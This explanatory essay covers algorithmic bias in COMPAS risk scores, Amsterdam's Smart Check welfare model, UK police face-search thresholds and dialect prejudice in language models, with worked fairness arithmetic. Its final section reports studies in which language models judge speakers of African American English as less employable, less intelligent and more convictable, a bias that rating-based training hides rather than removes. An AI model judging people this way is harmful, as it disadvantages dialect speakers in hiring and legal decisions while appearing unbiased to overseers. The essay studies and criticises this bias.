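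Predicting only violent arrests would probably leave less room for police discretion, but such arrests are rare and so harder to predict. According to ProPublica, only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit violent crimes were later arrested for one.

### A 2026 reanalysis

In an August 2026 article, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the biased label changes the debate about how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. If arrests are a poor measure of crime, a fairer model that predicts arrests less accurately may be no worse at predicting crime. They also claim that common models make the bias in the data worse.

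To show this, they trained a logistic regression on the Broward County records. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the records, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

The article calls this an increase of 20.58 per cent, but going from 2.07 to 2.66 is an increase of 28.5 per cent. The smaller figure comes from the inverse ratios, 0.4821 and 0.3755, where 1 would mean that both groups had the same rate. The authors measured how far each ratio falls short of 1 and calculated the growth in that shortfall:

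(0.6245 − 0.5179) / 0.5179 = 20.58%

Both figures are valid descriptions of the change, but they measure different things. The paper also attributes 20.58 per cent of the final bias to the model and 79.42 per cent to the data. This split is wrong even by the paper's own measure, because the model added 0.1066 to a final shortfall of 0.6245, or 17 per cent of it.

A larger problem is that, according to the article's appendix, the model was trained to predict COMPAS's scores, not arrests. The article describes the records as COMPAS's training data, but they contain the scores that COMPAS produced. The model therefore learned to imitate COMPAS, and its imitation had a wider racial gap than the original. This resembles the amplification in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, where a yes-or-no rule exaggerated a slight bias. The result does not show that COMPAS exaggerated the bias in arrest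 records.

Other details weaken the result. Each person appears in the data about three times, once for each type of score. A score of 5 counts as low risk in the main text and high risk in the appendix. The paper estimates that race itself raised Black people's scores by 12 to 19 per cent and reports controlling for criminal history, but the appendix lists no variable for it. Some of that estimate could therefore reflect differences in criminal records.

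To test whether adjusting for fairness makes predictions less accurate, the paper compared standard models with adjusted ones and checked their predictions against a corrected version of ProPublica's rearrest data. ProPublica had applied its two-year limit inconsistently, which made rearrest look more common than it was. That error would have inflated the base rates and precision, but should have had little effect on the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who were not rearrested.

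One adjustment was designed to flag the same share of Black people as of others ("demographic parity"). The other was designed to give both groups the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate ("equalized odds"). The totals below combine the article's separate counts for the two groups. They cover 1,244 people, of whom 441 were arrested again.

| Model | People flagged | Flagged wrongly | Reoffenders missed | Accuracy |
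|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, first comparison | 300 | 90 | 231 | 74.2% |
| Demographic parity | 23 | 3 | 421 | 65.9% |
| Standard, second comparison | 431 | 141 | 151 | 76.5% |
| Equalized odds | 219 | 39 | 261 | 75.9% |

The demographic parity model treated the groups alike by flagging almost nobody. Flagging nobody would have been 64.5 per cent accurate. The model is probably no better at predicting crime, unless nearly all the arrests it missed were unfounded.

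The equalized odds model supports the paper's claim better, since it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The gap in false positive rates between Black people and others shrank from 17 points to 5. But the model did not equalise the error rates, and it still missed 51 per cent of Black reoffenders and 72 per cent of others. It also flagged half as many people as the standard model, so it wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more reoffenders. Accuracy hardly changes because both kinds of error count equally towards it, though a court might not consider them equally bad. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of people detained fixed, so their estimate of the trade-off measures something different.

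Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that a model that scores as less accurate against a biased label may not actually be less accurate. But to show that the adjusted model predicts crime better, they would need to know who actually reoffended, and nobody has that data. Their criticism is also weaker for an estimate based on violent arrests than for one that includes arrests for drug possession.

Emily Black and colleagues offer a more practical argument. They point out that a prediction problem nearly always has several models of about equal accuracy, so a developer can look for the one that treats groups most equally and may find an improvement with very little loss of accuracy. The same fact makes individual scores somewhat arbitrary. Castillo (2026), describing a new study of recidivism prediction, says that similarly accurate models can rate the same inmates' risk differently, and recommends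 using the lower rating when in doubt. This would spare people a high rating that depended on which model an authority bought, though it would probably also miss more of those who go on to reoffend.

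## Amsterdam's attempt to build an unbiased welfare check

Amsterdam tried to decide what would count as fair before its software affected anyone. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to pick out the welfare applications that most needed investigating. The city had good reason to be careful, because other Dutch authorities were already doing serious harm with similar tools.

In the worst case, the childcare benefits scandal, tax officials over six years wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. The tax office scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, using a program that Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the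 risk classification model. It is unclear how much of the harm this program caused. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021) because the tax office had used data on applicants' second nationality without needing it, partly for automatic risk classification, as Enforcement Tracker explains.

Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk until 2021 and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Journalists who obtained the model describe it in Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Its 315 inputs included age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists scored everyone in the data once as a man and once as a woman, much as Collier had done with one applicant at St George's, and ran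 similar tests on the other inputs. Women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch got higher scores. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. The city also had a script for detecting bias but did not use it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the city could have spotted the problem before launch by examining the list of inputs.

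### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam a caseworker looks over each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first look, but it could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third employee made the decision.

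The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a trait protected by discrimination law, and the designers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 went to the investigators.

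The labels came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were marked "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. This gap is to be expected when investigators mostly see people who are already under suspicion. The city also admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation, so the model was learning from past officials' judgement, as Franglen's program had.

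### Four ways to compare the groups

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers per 1,000 applicants.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Needed investigation | 597 | 470 |
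| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The second row can be calculated from the others. For example, the model wrongly flagged 177 non-Dutch applicants, who were 43.88 per cent of those who did not need investigating. So about 403 non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, and the other 597 did. The shares who needed investigating, 60 and 47 per cent, are so high that the sample can hardly have been typical of all applicants.

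The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistakes.

The city chose the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. A needless investigation can be frightening, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. The false positive share is also more practical because it can be calculated without knowing how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

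Its weakness is that it divides by everyone in the group, including those who did need investigating. If p is the base rate:

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

If the city had brought the share of all applicants wrongly flagged to 15 per cent in both groups, the base rates above mean that a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have had a 37 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 28 per cent for a Dutch applicant. The difference nearly disappears when few people need investigating. With base rates of 5 and 8 per cent, the same 15 per cent share would give false positive rates of 15.8 and 16.3 per cent. The city's choice was therefore more reasonable for ordinary applicants than for this sample.

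In May 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

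### Reweighting the past

The city tried to correct the bias against non-Western applicants by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each example counts. An error on an example with a weight of 2 counts as much as the same error on two ordinary examples.

Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data are labeled "investigation-worthy". The aim is to make each group look as if 50 of its 100 applicants had that label.

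| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions. In the weighted data, nationality on its own no longer predicts the label, so using other inputs as proxies for nationality improves the model's predictions less. The model can still learn that undeclared assets, for example, are associated with errors, because that pattern holds within each group. The program needs people's nationality to set the weights, but not to score new applicants.

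Reweighting doesn't correct any label. If an official wrongly marked a non-Western applicant as suspicious, that record counts for less, but so do the records of non-Western applicants whom officials marked correctly.

At first it seemed to work. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

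Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Lighthouse Reports found that, among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, the model was already more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and that reweighting widened the gap.

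### Must one bias rise when another falls?

Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports says this is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

The theorems from the COMPAS dispute show only that certain measures can't all be equal when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. They don't imply that narrowing one gap must widen another, and they don't cover the false positive share.

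One counterexample is enough to disprove "always". With the same base rates of 60 and 47 per cent, a hypothetical new model flags 400 people in each group of 1,000, 140 of them wrongly. The table compares it with the first model and with a version of the first model that has a higher threshold for non-Dutch applicants. That version flags 80 fewer non-Dutch people, 40 of whom had done nothing wrong. Each figure in the table is the non-Dutch percentage minus the Dutch one.

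| Gap in percentage points | First model | Higher threshold for non-Dutch | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 10.4 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| False discovery rate | −6.3 | −9.2 | 0 |

The new model narrows every gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It finds 51 more of the Dutch applicants who need investigating while wrongly flagging only three more who don't. The city could not have achieved this by adjusting thresholds, because it would take better information about Dutch applicants. The new model also misses 94 more of the non-Dutch applicants who need investigating, so equal figures for the two groups would not necessarily make it a better model.

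The middle column is closer to what a city can do with the model it has. People just above a threshold are more likely than other flagged people to have nothing wrong. Raising the threshold for non-Dutch applicants therefore makes the remaining flags on them more accurate, and those flags were already more accurate than flags on Dutch applicants. The trade-off Lighthouse Reports describes is real and common, but it depends on how well the model predicts. The harm to parents was not inevitable either, since no theorem implies that correcting for nationality must make a model less fair to parents.

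### The pilot

Smart Check began screening real applications in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam says it started in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications in total.

The earlier bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations mostly increased, although the main purpose had been to reduce them, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

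The city gives a more favourable account. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its data, which the city had supplied, so its account is easier to check. But the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither side could compare the two methods on the same applicants.

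Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

### Why the results changed

The rise in investigations is the easier result to explain. The model had learned from cases of which more than half were investigation-worthy, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, give a rough correction:

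real odds = odds from the score × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

If half the training cases but only 7 per cent of real applicants needed investigating, an applicant who scored 0.56 had about a 9 per cent chance of needing investigation. The score gives odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, which fall to about 0.096 after adjusting for the lower rate among real applicants. To flag only people with a real chance above 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The calculation shows how far off a threshold can be when the training cases are untypical, though it assumes that they differed from real applicants only in the proportion who needed investigating.

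A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have removed the new bias, which Lighthouse Reports finds harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected the bias by nationality, but the bias by sex also reversed, and the city never reweighted by sex.

The applicants may also have changed, since those in the pilot applied at least a year after those in the earlier test. A model that relies on assets and past addresses can start making different mistakes when different people apply, even if nobody alters it. The investigators may have judged applications differently too, because their verdicts had no consequences in the earlier test, while in the pilot they were handling real cases. "Investigation-worthy" was a matter of interpretation, so a stricter reading in the pilot could have turned correct flags into wrong ones.

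Chance is also a plausible explanation. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of all applicants, a 22 per cent difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would still occur about 18 per cent of the time if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of applicants, that probability would be just under 5 per cent. Lighthouse Reports compared eight pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one pair would differ by chance.

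With 10 per cent wrongly flagged, the city would have needed about 7,000 applications for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference. De Koning's extra year might have supplied roughly that many. The same caution applies to the earlier success, because a test that is too small can miss bias that exists.

### Whether the city should have tried

The strongest reason for trying was that the existing process worked badly. More than half the investigations of applications found nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city. People who received too much also had to repay it, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the city mainly wanted to keep them out of debt. The city predicted that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Amsterdam had previously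 used a cruder tool, the fraud scorecard, whose signs of risk included driving a taxi and living in a poor neighbourhood, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*.

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard the plans in late 2021. Its criticism led the designers to drop age and other inputs, but in March 2022 it advised the city to stop the project. It objected to the lack of democratic control, and argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

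That last objection would apply even to a model that treated all groups alike, because when fraud is this rare, most of the people a model flags are likely to be honest. Smart Check was also meant to find innocent mistakes that could lead to debt, so some honest applicants might have benefited from a check, though perhaps not if fraud investigators carried it out.

When the city tested its caseworkers' decisions, it found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as Smart Check had been in the pilot. Few authorities run such a test before introducing software, and without it Amsterdam could not have known whether a biased model was better or worse than its staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by stopping, the city also chose to return to a biased process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that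 the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so.

Berkers is right to compare the software with the caseworkers rather than with perfection. But the pilot gave no clear evidence that Smart Check was better, and continuing would have meant testing it on people who depended on the outcome. The city could have gone on scoring applications without acting on the results, as it had in 2022, until it had enough data to tell whether the software was better. It could also have used what it learned to correct the caseworkers.

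In April 2024, the city council accepted the decision to stop. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. It promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Bodaar said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as "Out of use", though in September 2025 its entry still contained the statement that the model treated almost all groups more equally than staff did.

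## Face searches in the UK police database and the choice of threshold

Amsterdam gave up Smart Check because it could not be sure that the program treated people fairly. British police chiefs faced a similar problem in September 2024, when they learned that their software for finding suspects' faces made far more mistakes with some groups than with others. They reduced the bias by raising the threshold, which didn't require buying anything, but went back to the old setting a month later.

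### How a face search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Officers who have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, can search the database for that face. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes three steps. The software finds the face in the picture, turns its features into a list of numbers called a template, and compares this with the templates of the photographs on file. In modern systems a neural network produces the templates. Its developers train it until pictures of the same person give similar numbers and pictures of different people do not. One common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two templates, a and b:

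similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Comparing (3, 4) with (4, 3) gives a score of 24/25, or 0.96, while comparing (3, 4) with (4, −3) gives 0. The software ranks the photographs by score and returns those with the highest scores, leaving out any below the threshold.

If the suspect is not in the database, the best match is somebody else, and only the threshold can keep that person off the list. A larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

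### From Gender Shades to current algorithms

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guessed people's sex from photographs. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, but the study prompted the US standards institute NIST to examine identification too, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

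NIST's 2019 report covered 189 algorithms, many of which wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. These errors were generally most common for African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones, but several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. This suggests that the training photographs matter, since a network trained on few faces from a group may produce similar templates for different people in that group.

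Algorithms have become much more accurate since then, but large relative differences remain. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells such software, relays a finding that the best-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio compares two extreme groups, and both error rates could be very low.

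### Testing the police software

The British police use an algorithm that the company Cognitec released in 2020. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) reports a test of it that the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 images. The images showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, and nearly all were real custody photographs.

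In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's custody-style photograph was in the database. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The table gives the results per 1,000 searches.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person in database: correctly found** | 919 | 974 | 990 | 995 | 998 |
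| **Person not in database: someone wrongly returned** | | | | | |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| Asian women | 0 | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
| Asian men | 0 | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |

At a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database would produce about 55 false matches for Black people, 40 for Asian people and 0.4 for white people. Almost all the false matches for Black people were for women. People aged 21 to 29 had 52 false matches per 1,000 searches, compared with 1 for those over 41.

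The differences by race are too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratios are uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the rate for white people is based on so few errors that its margin of error is as large as the rate.

Raising the threshold can make the bias look smaller or larger, depending on the measure. Going from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the gap between Black and white women from 567 false matches per 1,000 searches to 98, but raises the ratio from about 5 to about 99. The relative difference also grows in hiring when a stricter cutoff lets fewer people pass. The gap seems the better guide to harm here, because a higher threshold reduces false matches in every group. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but its success in finding people who were in the database varied by group, at 98 per cent for Asian people, 91 per cent for white people and 87 per cent for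 Black people.

### The setting police use

The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to disclose the threshold in use. But the Home Office says that, at the police setting, the algorithm found the right person in over 99 per cent of the test searches where that was possible. In the laboratory's results, that rate was 97.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.80. The police threshold is therefore probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

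The table doesn't show the error rates of real police searches. The police database has about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, and so more potential lookalikes. Its mix of people is also different. The laboratory cites arrest figures with about 13 white women for every Black woman, whereas the test database had equal numbers. If custody photographs follow a similar pattern, a search for a white woman is compared against many more white women who could be mistaken for her, which could narrow the gap in error rates. Pictures in real searches are also often worse than the volunteers' clear, well-focused ones.

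A false match directly harms the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The person in the suspect's picture isn't on file and isn't directly harmed. The wrongly matched person usually belongs to the same group as the suspect, so who is wrongly matched depends partly on which groups police search for most.

The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match arrests, still using the balanced test database. Black women made up about 1 per cent of the people searched for, but 9 per cent of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70. Their share of those false matches was 37 per cent when the laboratory searched for equal numbers from each group. The laboratory concluded that who is searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Even an algorithm without that bias would put more innocent Black people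 under suspicion if police ran more searches for Black suspects.

### One month at a higher threshold

The Home Office had seen signs of bias before this test. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the department upgraded the search algorithm in 2021 and tested it in 2022. Correct matches had increased sevenfold, but false positives were more frequent for women than for men, and performance varied by race.

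In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) dates the laboratory's first findings to March 2024. Police chiefs heard about them that September and ministers in October. After learning of the bias, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold. In documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the council acknowledged that this greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month.

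The public and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found out more than a year later. The ICO was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told it before.

The police had a serious argument for going back to the earlier threshold. British forces ran about 21,000 searches a month in 2024, so a fall from 56 to 14 per cent in the share that returned possible matches would mean about 9,000 fewer searches a month with anyone to investigate. Some of the people missed could have been rapists or burglars whom the police could not identify any other way. The police also argued that a false match need not hurt anyone, because a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check each result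 and look for other evidence before acting.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". Fussey added that convenience is a weak reason for overriding fundamental rights, and that false matches waste police time and harm the people wrongly identified.

The drop from 56 to 14 per cent isn't enough to settle this argument, because a possible match may be the wrong person. How much the police lost under the higher threshold depends on how many of the results that disappeared were correct matches rather than lookalikes.

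On the laboratory's clear photographs, a modest increase in the threshold would have been worthwhile. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women, of whom 400 are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software finds 398 of the 400 and wrongly returns someone in 59 of the other 600 searches. At 0.85, it finds 392, which is 6 fewer, and makes 7 such false matches, which is 52 fewer.

The forces' experience was probably worse than this. A blurred security camera picture may get a low score even against the right person's photograph, so a threshold that suits clear portraits can hide many correct matches. The council may also have raised the threshold above 0.85.

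Scottish figures suggest that few searches yield a useful lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the same database by Police Scotland, or 1.5 per cent. If searches elsewhere are at all similar, most possible matches produce no useful lead. The police could have checked this by sampling the results that the higher threshold removed and finding out how many had led to the right person, which would have been a much better basis for the decision than a count of leads.

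### Whether the reviewers caught the mistakes

The case for the lower threshold depends heavily on how well people check the results, which the laboratory did not test. Software that searches millions of faces for the closest likeness will find strangers who look like the suspect, so comparing the two pictures again may not reveal the mistake. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as where the person was at the time, is a much better check.

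In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on how forces use retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored photographs. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Staff also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

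The safeguard sometimes failed in the way critics had feared. CaraComp also reports from the inspection that police did not always record their searches, so it would be difficult to work out how often this happened. Some of the people at risk should not have been in the database, because forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

Careful checking is more important because the searches produce so many results. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent of them, about 215,000, returned at least one possible match for somebody to check. In August 2026, audits by the data protection regulator found gaps, and Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists training and staff's understanding of their responsibilities among the areas needing improvement.

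As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The elected police and crime commissioners of England and Wales said in a statement quoted by DIGIT that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". The lack of reports was also weak evidence that no harm had occurred, because the records had gaps. Two months later, according to POST, the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man.

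### An arrest in Detroit

An American case shows how a face search can also undermine the check that follows it. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over the theft of watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Police then put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft itself, picked him out.

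The line-up mostly repeated the search, so it added little independent evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so it is unsurprising that someone who knew the thief only from that video also picked him. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

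Neither arrest proves demographic bias. Face searches also misidentify white people, and a single case can't show whether the software would have made the same mistake with someone of another race. That requires testing many people from each group, as the laboratory did. The Detroit case does show that officers can collect a second piece of evidence, as the rules require, and still learn nothing new.

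### The replacement

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this algorithm on the same set of volunteers' photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to trial it early in 2026 and expected it to be operational that year. In November 2026 the inspectors still reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the old algorithm was in use for at least part of their inspection.

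A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The department was more careful in its own summary, which describes an algorithm that "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". In the laboratory's test, the old algorithm also had a setting, 0.85, at which false matches did not differ significantly between groups. A better algorithm should let the police use such a setting and lose fewer correct matches, but they will still have to choose it and keep to it when forces ask for more leads.

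## Language models: bias that does not show in the text

The National Physical Laboratory could count the face-search software's mistakes because every test search had a right answer. Language models, which learn to produce and judge text by training on large amounts of it, are harder to check. A model can write politely about a group and still give worse judgements about its members than about other people. Organisations already use these models to summarise care records and score job applicants.

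A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. Its developers feed it text from the web and adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next word more probable, so that word serves as the label. If web pages often mock people who write in a certain dialect, insulting words become more probable after text in that dialect, even where nobody mentions race.

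Most developers then train the model on human ratings. People compare answers and say which is better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This works well against openly racist answers, which raters score low. But a rater who sees a model recommend a job as a cook can't tell that the model would have recommended a better job if the same applicant had written in another dialect.

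### The same tweet in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and translated each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also compared unpaired tweets in the two dialects and got broadly the same results.

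The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective x is roughly:

association = average of log( P(x after dialect tweet) / P(x after standard tweet) )

If "lazy" has a probability of 2 per cent after the dialect version and 1 per cent after the standard one, the score is positive, even though the model would rarely write "lazy" after either. The method can therefore detect a bias that would seldom appear in the model's answers.

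The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white Americans had also chosen for Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave much more favourable adjectives. To see what effect training on human ratings had, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without such ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with them. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

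| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about Black people | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small change in the second row could be chance. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if raters corrected the bias they could see. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common datasets of human ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Larger models understood the dialect better and were less prejudiced when asked about race, but they were more prejudiced against the dialect.

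The bias also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English to jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they imposed death rather than life imprisonment on 27.7 per cent of dialect speakers and 22.8 per cent of standard English speakers.

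No court decides cases this way, and if a model convicts 62 per cent of people because of a harmless tweet, its verdicts are not based on evidence. The gap between the dialects is more informative than the conviction rates. Even the gap may exaggerate the model's underlying preference, because the researchers counted whichever verdict was more probable, and a yes-or-no rule can turn a slight preference into a consistent one, as in the face experiment.

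### Newer models

These models are now old, but later tests have found the same kind of bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. When asked whether the writer was hireable, all 19 answered "yes" less often for the dialect version, by an average of 31 percentage points. For "professional tone", the average gap was 77 points.

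The question about tone is weaker evidence of bias, because a model's answer may correctly reflect that many employers consider the dialect unprofessional. That doesn't explain the intelligence ratings, which were lower for speakers of the dialect in 16 of the 19 models, and lower by an average of 18 points across all the models. The researcher constructed the texts and used only a few, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in ordinary writing.

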